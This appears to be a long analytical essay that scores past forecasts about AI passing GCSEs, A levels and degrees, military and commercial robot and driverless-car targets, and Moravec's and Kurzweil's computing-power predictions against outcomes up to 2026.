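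A study at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, was broader but took place under laboratory conditions. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 written questions from the exams and assignments of 50 courses. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways, and the most common answer was right 65.8% of the time.

Borges and colleagues then grouped the courses by degree. For the bachelor's degree in physics, GPT-4 scored at least 50% in every course they had sampled. It passed 56% of the courses if the pass mark was 60%, but only a third if it was 70%. The sample covered between a third and two-thirds of the required courses in each programme, and it left out projects and anything that depended on an image. GPT-4 also graded the written answers, and on the answers that human teachers also marked, it was slightly more generous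 than they were.

Their results also bear on the idea of a school ladder, because later courses weren't necessarily harder for GPT-4 than earlier ones. At the 60% mark, it passed 67% of the sampled courses in the bachelor's programme in computer science and 83% in the master's. They attributed the difference to the kind of question, because the bachelor's courses had more mathematical derivations and the master's courses had more text and code. Difficulty still mattered within the bachelor's level, where GPT-4 did 38 percentage points worse on questions that teachers rated "very hard" than on those they rated "very easy".

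Whole courses are a tougher test than selected questions, since one weak type of assignment lowers the total. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an American trial in which ChatGPT earned 60.6% in one electrical engineering course, a D, and failed others, with exam marks as low as 23%. *The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) covers a full semester of control systems, the engineering of things like autopilots, at the University of Illinois. The researchers imitated a student making as little effort as possible and used ChatGPT for all 115 pieces of work. It got 82.24%, a B, against a class average of 84.99%, and did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects. The two trials used different courses, so progress in the models can't explain all of the difference between the D and the B.

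In another blind-marked trial, mathematicians submitted AI answers to all eight assessments of a first-year university maths curriculum, and the overall marks were at the level of a first-class degree. They assembled each submission from separate responses to individual questions, and people transcribed the answers before marking. Unlike the Reading experiment, the trial covered a complete year of written papers, but only for one year of study in one subject.

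By August 2026, MIT researchers had concluded that AI could credibly complete most undergraduate assignments (reported in Cullen 2026, *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*). A degree requires more than this, because a student who can't do the final project may not graduate, however well she does in everything else.

### GCSEs and A levels by 2026

By 2026 examiners were asking whether AI could also mark GCSEs. In January the head of Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, told a parliamentary committee that AI was not ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). In June *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, 2026) presented a test of language models based on real GCSE work that had been marked twice. Markers have a mark scheme that candidates don't see,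 so evidence about AI markers does not show how a model would score as a candidate.

By 2025, researchers had moved far beyond the school syllabus to find questions that would still challenge the best models. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that appeared that year, consists of questions that specialists wrote to be very hard for AI. It doesn't lead to a qualification, and a model could do badly on it and still get straight As at A level, so it has no bearing on whether Pearson was right.

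### Three meanings of "pass"

Pearson told Lee that an AI would have "passed" its exams and "gained" a degree. He could have meant at least three things. A machine might give enough correct answers in a laboratory, where researchers choose the questions and often do the marking. It might get a passing mark from human examiners who don't know they are marking a machine's work. Or an exam board or university might accept it as a candidate and give it the qualification.

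If correct answers in a laboratory are enough, 2023 is the earliest year that is easy to defend for both GCSE and A level. ChatGPT's history answers in January are direct but thin evidence for GCSE. GPT-4's AP grades in March strengthen the case, because AP biology goes well beyond GCSE biology and many British universities accept good AP grades from American applicants in place of A levels. For a degree, the EPFL study supports 2024 if the written questions alone are enough and 50% is a pass. If projects are also required, the date would be later, or not yet reached.

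There is only indirect evidence that a machine could pass school exams marked by blind examiners. In 2023 the Reading markers passed GPT-4's first-year university papers, which students sit a year after their A levels. It's reasonable to infer that the same model would have passed A levels and GCSEs in subjects where candidates write prose. The inference is weaker for papers full of diagrams, or for a GCSE in drama. A reader who trusts EDsmart's press release could argue that a machine could already have passed in essay subjects in 2021. GPT-4 passed individual degree modules in 2023, but nobody has published a trial in which blind examiners passed a machine in all the work required for a degree.

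No exam board or university is known to have awarded an AI a GCSE, an A level or a degree. The invented students at Reading had accounts and received marks but never graduated.

In the table, the date errors for BT's 2005 timeline are measured from the middle of each forecast window, which is 2010 for GCSE, 2013 for A level and 2015 for a degree. Measuring from the last year of each window would reduce each error by two years.

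| What counts as a pass | Exam | Earliest defensible year | Error against 2011 | Error against the 2005 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a laboratory | GCSE | 2023 | +12 | +13 |
| Correct answers in a laboratory | A level | 2023 | +12 | +10 |
| Correct answers in a laboratory | Degree | 2024, written questions only | +13 | +9 |
| Passing mark from blind examiners | GCSE | 2023, by inference | +12 | +13 |
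| Passing mark from blind examiners | A level | 2023, by inference | +12 | +10 |
| Passing mark from blind examiners | Degree | none by late 2026 | at least +15 | at least +11 |
| Award to an enrolled candidate | GCSE | none by late 2026 | at least +15 | at least +16 |
| Award to an enrolled candidate | A level | none by late 2026 | at least +15 | at least +13 |
| Award to an enrolled candidate | Degree | none by late 2026 | at least +15 | at least +11 |

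However it is interpreted, Pearson's date was at least 12 years too early, an error longer than the period his forecast covered. The 2005 timeline did somewhat better on A levels and degrees, mainly because Neild and Pearson had put them later. But their windows put five years between GCSE and degree, while the gap in the laboratory was about a year, because the models that could read a GCSE paper could also read most of a university one.

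The missing awards are weak evidence about what AI can do, because exam boards and universities give qualifications to people, and even a stronger model would not have received one by 2026. Some AI work has probably counted towards real certificates under human names. The head of Ofqual told the same committee that he was increasingly worried about students using AI to cheat in A-level coursework, which makes up as much as 20% of the grade in subjects such as history and English.

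## Robot forecasts by governments, industry and the military

Governments, armed forces and manufacturers usually began their robot forecasts with a need, such as a shortage of carers or a wish to lose fewer soldiers. They named a year by which robots should meet that need, and engineers then worked backwards from that year to set a deadline for each technical step.

Suppose that in 2005 a health ministry expects to be short of 100,000 carers by 2020 and decides to fill the gap with robots. If safety approval takes two years and trials in care homes take three, engineers need a working robot by 2015, and a hand that can grip a wet arm without hurting it by perhaps 2012. The ministry's forecast of the shortage may be very good, because everyone who will be old in 2020 is already alive, but it can't be used to predict how long the hand will take to develop. If the hand needs 25 years of research,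 the 2012 date will be wrong even if the shortage forecast is right.

A target can still be worth setting, because money and attention sometimes speed up an invention. The armed forces missed the best-known military target of the decade, but it helped to speed up the development of driverless cars.

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

In March 2000 John Warner, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed that a third of the aircraft designed to strike deep inside enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles driverless by 2015. According to Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he compared American deaths in past wars, from almost half a million in the Second World War to more than 50,000 in Vietnam, with Kosovo, where no Americans died in combat. He concluded that the country would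 never again accept losses on the old scale, so the armed forces had to move towards unmanned vehicles for the most dangerous missions. He also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits.

Neither reason concerned how well computers could recognize obstacles in 2000. Warner admitted that the deadlines were a challenge, and compared himself to a man who has to fire a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention". Paul Hoeper, the Army's head of weapons buying, said that developing the ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, but learning to fight with them would be difficult. Philip Condit, the chairman of Boeing, also thought the technology could come fairly quickly, and worried more about paying for large numbers of vehicles. He also asked whether unmanned vehicles could tell things apart as well as people do, which proved to be a more useful question than most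 of the others in the article.

Congress adopted both targets in the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), which became law in October 2000. The targets were goals with reporting requirements attached. The technical study came two years after Congress chose the date, when *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (National Research Council, 2002) recommended where the Army should concentrate its research to develop such vehicles.

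Later sources described the ground target differently from the law, which refers to operational ground combat vehicles in general. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007) restated it as a third of the combat vehicles in Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme. *The Pentagon's Robots* (Carafano and Gudgel, 2007) described it as a third of armed vehicles and weaponry. A later article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as 30% of all Army vehicles, which would include lorries. The share depends heavily on what the total includes, so the military could nearly meet one version of the target and fall far short of another.

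None of these versions necessarily requires AI. The Department of Defense counted a vehicle as unmanned if it carried no human operator, even if somebody was steering it by radio. Most of the military's ground robots were steered remotely. Carafano and Gudgel quoted press reports in 2007 that put nearly 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, up from 150 in 2004. Soldiers used them to search caves and deal with roadside bombs, and a person had to direct every movement. These robots, some of which weighed 30 pounds and fit in a backpack, could not replace tanks.

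The Army missed the target however it is interpreted. Carafano and Gudgel reported that only a quarter of the systems planned for Future Combat Systems would be robotic, including aircraft. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, which eliminated the fleet that the target covered under the department's narrower interpretation. As 2015 approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the goal had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

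Congress's aircraft target applied to the deep-strike force, which still depended on pilots in 2012. By then, the Congressional Research Service counted almost a third of all US military aircraft as unmanned, but most of these were small reconnaissance drones, many light enough to throw by hand. Drones spread faster than ground robots partly because the sky has few obstacles.

### The races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

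Warner had wanted the money to go to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because the Air Force had once resisted stealth technology that came from the agency. DARPA chose to offer prizes. In its Grand Challenge of March 2004, teams had to send a vehicle about 150 miles across the Mojave Desert with nobody on board and no remote control. No team finished. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles, about 5% of the course, before it became stuck. Carafano and Gudgel say the most common problem was steering around an obstacle without losing track of the vehicle's position.

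Eighteen months later, DARPA held the race again, over 132 miles. DARPA's results list five finishers, four of them within the ten-hour limit, though Carafano and Gudgel count six. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Teams had learned to combine satellite positioning with laser scanners and cameras. Stanford's software compared the ground near the car, which the lasers could measure, with the camera's view further ahead to learn what drivable ground looked like.

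In November 2007 the cars had to cover 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, obey California traffic law and deal with other moving vehicles, some driven by professionals. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon won with a Chevrolet Tahoe that General Motors had helped to develop. Three years earlier, economists had used driving in traffic as an example of something computers could not do.

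This rapid improvement made it natural to expect driverless cars soon, even though DARPA had tested the cars on closed streets with no children, cyclists or pedestrians. The six finishers drove about 360 miles in total that day, less than many commuters drive in two weeks.

### Driverless cars by 2018

Two months after the city race, General Motors said it would test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. In The New York Sun's *Driverless Cars May Hit the Road Within a Decade*, the company's head of research, Larry Burns, said drivers would probably use a driverless mode on highways at first and still drive themselves on local streets. In CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*, GM executives said such cars could be ready for sale within a decade. According to the article, the main obstacles might be regulation, liability, privacy and people's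 love of driving rather than the technology.

GM's 2018 target for driverless cars was less firm than the headlines suggested. ABC News' *CES 2008* (2008) expected GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to give a horizon of 15 years, or 2023, in a speech on the same plans. In Engadget's *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018* (2008), Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005 and had no stake in GM's schedule, called the goal "technically attainable" but was far from confident that driverless cars would be on the roads within a decade.

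GM's date was arguably right if road tests count, since Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, was already testing cars with an empty driver's seat on public roads in Arizona in late 2017. If the public has to be able to use the cars, the error is +2, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

Burns, however, was describing a car that people could buy. Mercedes-Benz began selling a system in Germany in 2022 that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In October 2025 GM announced that it would offer eyes-off highway driving in 2028. If GM keeps to this plan, it will be ten years late in delivering what Burns described.

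GM also tried to run taxis through Cruise, a start-up it bought in 2016. In 2022 Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. GM had expected regulation to be an obstacle, but the state acted in response to a failure of the technology. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

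### A robot in every home

In 2006, South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication expected every South Korean home to have a robot between 2015 and 2020, and the manager of its robot project said his personal goal was 2010. The ministry had good reason to want robots, since the population was ageing fast, the country had some of the world's best broadband, and electronics companies needed a new product to export. It planned to keep each robot cheap by moving most of the computing to servers that the robot would reach over the network.

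This solved the problem of putting a powerful computer into a cheap machine, but the main problem was getting robots to do physical tasks such as picking up a sock, which computing power alone did not solve. The ministry did not define how much a robot had to do to count. If a robot vacuum cleaner counts, many but not all Korean homes had one by the 2020s. If the robot has to help with housework in general, the error is at least +6 years, even measured from the last year of the window. South Korea did lead the world in factory robots, with 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

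In January 2007, *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007) compared robotics with the computer business of 30 years earlier. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, likened the robot arms in car factories to mainframe computers and expected smaller machines to spread as personal computers had. He gave no date of his own for a robot in every home, but he repeated a version of the Korean target with a 2013 deadline and a Japan Robot Association forecast that personal robots would be a $50 billion industry by 2025. Robot vacuums, the largest category of personal robot, brought in about $9 billion in 2024, according to the market research firm IDC.

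Gates's description of the machines has held up better than those figures. He expected only a few to look like the human-shaped robots of science fiction, and most to be "mobile peripheral devices that perform specific household tasks". Mike (2007), discussing the essay on a Microsoft blog, pointed out that this sounded like the Roomba, and that without the word "mobile" the description could also cover washing machines, microwaves and cookers. Most homes in rich countries had already had several of these appliances for decades.

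In April 2008, the US National Intelligence Council published a report on six technologies that might affect American interests by 2025, including service robots. *Disruptive Civil Technologies* cited an ageing population and a shortage of carers, and suggested that robots could be working alongside carers for the elderly by then. This forecast is hard to score because it said only that robots "could" be doing so. By 2025 some care homes had robots that carried meals or kept residents company, but carers still had to lift residents out of bed and wash them.

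### Androids, drivers and hands

Neild and Pearson made the most extreme robot forecast of the 2000s in the demographics section of BT's 2005 timeline. They predicted that androids would "form 10% of population" between 2016 and 2020. If they meant the world's population, this implies nearly 800 million human-shaped robots by 2020. Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, five years after the forecast period ended, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 60,000.

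Some of their other robot forecasts were much more accurate. They expected the number of industrial robots worldwide to pass one million in 2006–2010, and the number of domestic robots to pass four million, and both happened roughly on time. These forecasts extrapolated from sales of existing machines. The android forecast depended on a machine that nobody knew how to build, and then on factories to produce it by the hundred million within 15 years.

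They also forecast carrying and cleaning robots in a sensible order, with hospitals in 2008–2012, offices in 2011–2015 and homes in 2013–2017. Hospitals are easier for robots than homes because they have wide, flat corridors that staff can keep clear, while homes have stairs, pets and toys on the floor. By 2005, robots were already delivering linen and medicine in some hospitals. The forecast failed on homes, which it expected these robots to reach only two years after offices.

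*A Roadmap for US Robotics*, which a group of American roboticists presented to Congress in May 2009, defined its goals more carefully. It too began with needs, including competition in manufacturing and the cost of caring for an older population, but it broke each need down into the abilities robots would need and set goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead.

The driving goal for 2014 was a vehicle that could handle any modern town with well-lit, clearly marked roads about as safely as a person. By 2019 it was to handle any city and unpaved roads, and by 2024 every environment in which people can drive. Simple robot hands were to grasp objects reliably by 2014, and more complex ones were to be capable of limited fine manipulation by 2019. By 2024, robot hands were to have a sense of touch approaching a person's and handle the objects that factory workers use.

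This is close to the causal model that the BT timeline lacked. A reader in 2014 could compare the best self-driving cars and robot hands with the first set of goals, see that both were behind and adjust the later dates. The weakness was that the goals were evenly spaced at five, ten and fifteen years. Those intervals are convenient for a funding plan, but it would be a coincidence if three successive problems in both driving and gripping each took five years to solve.

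### Driverless taxis by early 2026

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu, the largest operator in China, reported more than 250,000 a week in October 2025. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and by February 2026 it was starting to remove the employees.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its analysis used crash reports that US operators must file with the regulator, so outsiders can check part of it. Some of the difference may come from comparing new, well-maintained cars with an average that includes drunk drivers and cars with old brakes. The regulator's records also show that Waymo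 recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct software that had let them pass stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US because children may be crossing.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, is a useful sceptic because he gave dates for his predictions. He published them on 1 January 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In his first scorecard, Brooks (2019) wrote that every driverless taxi service announced by then still had a human safety driver. He did not expect any service to pick up and drop off passengers wherever they wanted, even within a restricted part of a major US city, before 2032.

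On an ordinary reading, Brooks was too pessimistic. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years before his earliest date, for an error of −8. Brooks could object that he had ruled out cars with a human "even operating it remotely", but Waymo's remote staff can't be driving the cars in any normal sense. They give advice when a car's software is uncertain what to do, and Waymo told the US Senate in early 2026 that about 70 were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The service would work less well without them.

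### Home robots, humanoids and hands

A large market for home robots had appeared, as Gates expected, but most of the robots people bought were still vacuum cleaners, and the market had not led to a machine that could also clear the table. Manufacturers shipped about 20 million robot vacuums in 2024, by IDC's estimate. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, had sold more than 50 million robots by then, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after losing market share to cheaper Chinese competitors.

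In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a human-shaped home robot, at $20,000. For chores that NEO had not learned, owners could let a 1X employee operate it remotely through its cameras. Someone who buys NEO for those chores is partly paying for a person to do them, though remote operation may be a reasonable way to collect training data.

Humanoids had done more in factories and warehouses. The company Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina during an 11-month trial that ended in 2025. Agility Robotics said its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both figures come from the manufacturers, and both companies' robots repeated a narrow task in a place people had prepared for them. Neild and Pearson had expected android factory workers in 2011–2015, so a 2025 arrival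 gives an error of +12 years from the middle of that window.

Brooks's forecasts for these machines had held up better than his forecast for taxis. He wrote in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years, despite some impressive laboratory demonstrations, and he expected dexterous ones to be generally available no earlier than 2030. He expected an expensive robot that could find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2030, and one that could help an elderly person with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. These dates had not arrived by 2026, so the forecasts could not yet be fully judged.

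In the table, errors for open forecasts run to 2026, and errors for windows start from the middle year.

| Forecast | Target year | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | missed | at least +16 |
| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | missed | at least +11 |
| South Korea: a robot in every home | 2015–2020 | vacuum cleaners in many homes | at least +8 |
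| Gates: a robot in every home | none given | single-task robots common | cannot be scored |
| GM: driverless cars on the road | 2018 | public taxi service in 2020 | +2 |
| GM: driverless highway mode in its own cars | 2018 | GM plans it for 2028 | at least +8, still open |
| National Intelligence Council: robots helping to care for the elderly | 2025 | limited tasks only | depends on "could" |
| US roadmap: driving in any well-marked town | 2014 | selected cities only | at least +12, still open |
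| US roadmap: driving anywhere people can | 2024 | not reached | at least +2, still open |
| US roadmap: hands with near-human touch | 2024 | laboratory work | at least +2, still open |
| Neild and Pearson: android factory workers | 2011–2015 | narrow tasks by 2025 | +12 |
| Neild and Pearson: robots that clean, fetch and carry at home | 2013–2017 | not reached | at least +11, still open |
| Neild and Pearson: androids 10% of population | 2016–2020 | about 13,000 shipped in 2025 | at least +8, still open |

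### Why driving came late and housework later

The self-driving cars of 2007 could already steer, stop at junctions and overtake. Over the next 13 years, engineers worked largely on events that are rare on any one journey but common across a city, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Engineers had designed Waymo's cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but had not prepared them for hundreds of dead lights on the same evening. Many cars requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars stood still and blocked the street.

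Safety also takes a long time to prove, because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have about 1.26 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, or one for every 79 million. If a driverless car were as dangerous, the probability of it covering *n* miles without a death would be *e* to the power of −*n*/79 million. This falls to 5% at about 240 million miles, which is how far a company's cars would have to drive without a death before it could claim with 95% confidence that they were safer than people on this measure. The six finishers in the 2007 race together covered 360 miles. Companies can get an answer sooner from injuries, which are more frequent, but they still need millions of miles.

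Waymo made the problem smaller by choosing where to drive. It mapped each area in detail before carrying passengers, began in Phoenix, where the roads are wide and it almost never snows, and didn't offer motorway trips to most customers until late 2025. The maker of a household robot can't simplify the problem in the same way, because every buyer has different cupboards and leaves different things on the floor.

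Driving is also physically simpler than it looks. The computer controls the steering, accelerator and brakes, and its task is to avoid hitting things, whereas housework consists almost entirely of handling them. A person who lifts a wet glass feels it begin to slip and tightens her grip before she could have seen it move. In a September 2025 essay on humanoids, Brooks pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its skin, and argued that robots will not learn dexterity from videos because videos do not record what the hand felt.

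A household robot has to be more reliable than an exam candidate, who usually does very well with 80% of the marks and whose wrong answers harm nobody. If clearing a table takes 20 separate actions and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it will finish without a mistake on only about 67% of evenings (0.98 to the power of 20). On the others it may drop a plate, or put a knife where a toddler can reach it. To succeed on 99 evenings out of 100, it would need to get each action right about 99.95% of the time.

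Cost is another obstacle for home robots. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a robot to fold towels it had never seen before. It folded all 50 towels in the test but took about 25 minutes on each, and that model of robot went on sale the same year for $400,000. Expensive sensors can be worth buying for a taxi because it earns fares for most of the day, but a home robot does chores that families already do for free.

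The largest difference between robotics and exams is probably the training data. People had spent decades putting text online for their own reasons, and language models could be trained on it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large model. No comparable record existed of the forces in people's fingers as they washed dishes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, using about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robot managed parts of the work but still made mistakes.

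Roboticists disagree about how quickly they can close this gap. Some developers expect to do it with simulation, videos of people at work and operators who guide robots by hand. Goldberg argued for first using conventional engineering to make robots useful at limited jobs, so that they collect data while they work. Waymo expanded in roughly this way. The approach is harder in homes, where a robot that can do only one job has to compete with existing appliances such as dishwashers.

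## Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought robots could not yet do housework because their computers were too slow. He extrapolated trends in computer hardware to forecast a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Ray Kurzweil used the same method to forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Unlike BT with its timeline, both men published the numbers behind their forecasts, so readers can see which numbers were wrong.

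### The calculation

The method has three inputs. *B* is the computing power of the human brain, *C* is the computing power that $1,000 buys today, and *D* is the number of years *C* takes to double. A $1,000 computer matches the brain after log₂(*B*/*C*) doublings. (The log₂ of 8 is 3, because doubling something three times makes it eight times larger.) The forecast is therefore:

date = today + *D* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

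Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a small step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. If $1,000 bought 1,000 MIPS in 2000 and the brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, a $1,000 computer has to become 100,000 times faster to match the brain, which takes 16.6 doublings. It reaches that speed in 2025 if each doubling takes 1.5 years, and in 2033 if each takes two years. The table gives the dates for other values of the brain's computing power, *B*, and the doubling time, *D*.

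| Brain's computing power (MIPS) | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 13.3 | 2013 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 100 million | 16.6 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 1 billion | 19.9 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10 billion | 23.3 | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |

A small error in *D* changes the forecast date more than a large error in *B*, even though nobody has a reliable way to measure a brain in instructions per second. A tenfold error in *B* moves the date by only five to seven years if doublings take 1.5 to two years. If doublings take two years instead of 1.5, computers take eight years longer to match a brain of 100 million MIPS. *B* would have to be about 46 times too low to cause the same delay at 1.5 years per doubling.

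The formula dates only the hardware. To get a date for AI, the forecaster also has to say when the software will be ready.

### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, and found it far too slow to do so in real time. He concluded that the computer was even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. To compare the two, he needed a part of the nervous system whose job engineers also knew how to program, and he later chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

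In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina looks for edges and movement at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). He estimated that the brain was about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

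The last step assumes that all brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as the retina, an assumption Moravec could not check directly. The figure applies to efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second.

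Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about three million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, so he could also have called a third or a three-hundredth plausible.

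Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed over 30 years.

| When he made the estimate | Brain's computing power (MIPS) | What he expected to provide it | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 million | an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 million | a supercomputer, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
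| Mid-1980s | 10 million | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 million | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The early dates depended on somebody paying for a huge project, and nobody did. From the mid-1980s Moravec assumed that AI would have to wait for ordinary computers to become powerful enough. Between the last two rows, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold and his assumed budget fell tenfold. Together these changes require 6.6 more doublings in computing power per dollar, which would take 10 to 13 years at the rates in the example above. His date hardly moved, because he had also found that computing was getting cheaper faster than before.

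In 1998, Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He believed that computer performance was by then doubling every year, and at that rate a $1,000 machine would get there before 2020. The extra decade mattered because the yearly doublings did not last.

### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec based a schedule for robots on the hardware trend and restated it in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). He expected that by 2010, human-sized robots with 20,000 MIPS and the mental abilities of a lizard would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish. They would handle only situations their programmers had foreseen. Robots with 100,000 MIPS, about as clever as mice, would learn from experience to repeat whatever worked and avoid whatever broke things. Robots with five million MIPS, about as much computing power as a monkey,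 would practise each task in a simulation first. By 2040, robots with 100 million MIPS would be able to reason as people do.

He gave no dates for the mouse and monkey stages in the article. *Moravec Evolution*, a second-hand summary, puts the learning robots in 2010–2020 and the simulating ones in 2020–2030, which is consistent with a new generation of robots about every ten years.

Moravec had already pushed back his date for lizard-like robots once. In the summary of a 1991 essay, *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible, which implies about 2001. The original version of *Rise of the Robots*, from December 1999, gave dates of 2010 for lizard-like robots and 2040 for human-like ones. The 2008 version kept both dates.

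The lizard forecast is a good test of the method because the hardware arrived on time. Moravec noted in 2008 that a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS, more than twice what he thought a lizard needed. By his estimate, even a 10,000-MIPS home computer should have been enough to guide a robot reliably through an unfamiliar house. The home robots on sale in 2010 were mostly vacuum cleaners, and sixteen years later no robot could do his list of chores reliably in any home, so processing power can't have been the only obstacle.

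### Kurzweil's date of 2029

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at 10 quadrillion calculations per second. If a calculation counts as an instruction, that is 10 billion MIPS, or 100 times Moravec's estimate. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he doubled his figure to 20 quadrillion but still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020.

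Kurzweil's target was 100 times higher than Moravec's, so he should have needed 6.6 more doublings, but his hardware date was about ten years earlier. The difference comes from the doubling time, *D*. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book in The Spectator, writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005, so $1,000 bought 12 billion. Reaching 10 quadrillion by 2020 would take 19.7 doublings in 15 years, or one about every nine months. That is faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for information technology in general.

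Kurzweil repeated the forecast at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2008, and newspapers around the world picked it up. iTnews ran the story as *Machines to match human brain by 2029*. Connor (2008), in *Computers 'to match human brains by 2030'*, wrote that computer chips had doubled in power every two years for half a century, then quoted Kurzweil as saying that price-performance generally doubled every year. From the 2005 figures, doubling every year gives a hardware date of 2025, and doubling every two years gives 2044.

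Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045 for the "singularity", relies on hardware even more directly. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines, traces the date to the point when each year's new computers would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. Kurzweil gave little reason for choosing this threshold, which determines the date, and AI Impacts could not see why the disruption would come at that point rather than much earlier.

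### The bend in Kurzweil's curve

The nine-month doublings required progress to speed up, as Kurzweil said it had for a century. In his 2008 article, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had taken three years to double from 1910 until 1950, then two years until 1966, and that it now took only one. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, his data bend upwards. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he called the growth "perfectly smooth" and "doubly exponential".

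The upward bend in Kurzweil's curve depends heavily on machines built before the silicon chip. A smooth curve through all the points (his looks like a cubic) has to drop steeply on the left to reach the slow calculators of the early 20th century, and the same equation then makes it climb steeply on the right. The slowness of those calculators therefore raises the forecast for 2020, even though the history of mechanical and relay machines is a poor guide to how fast chipmakers can shrink transistors.

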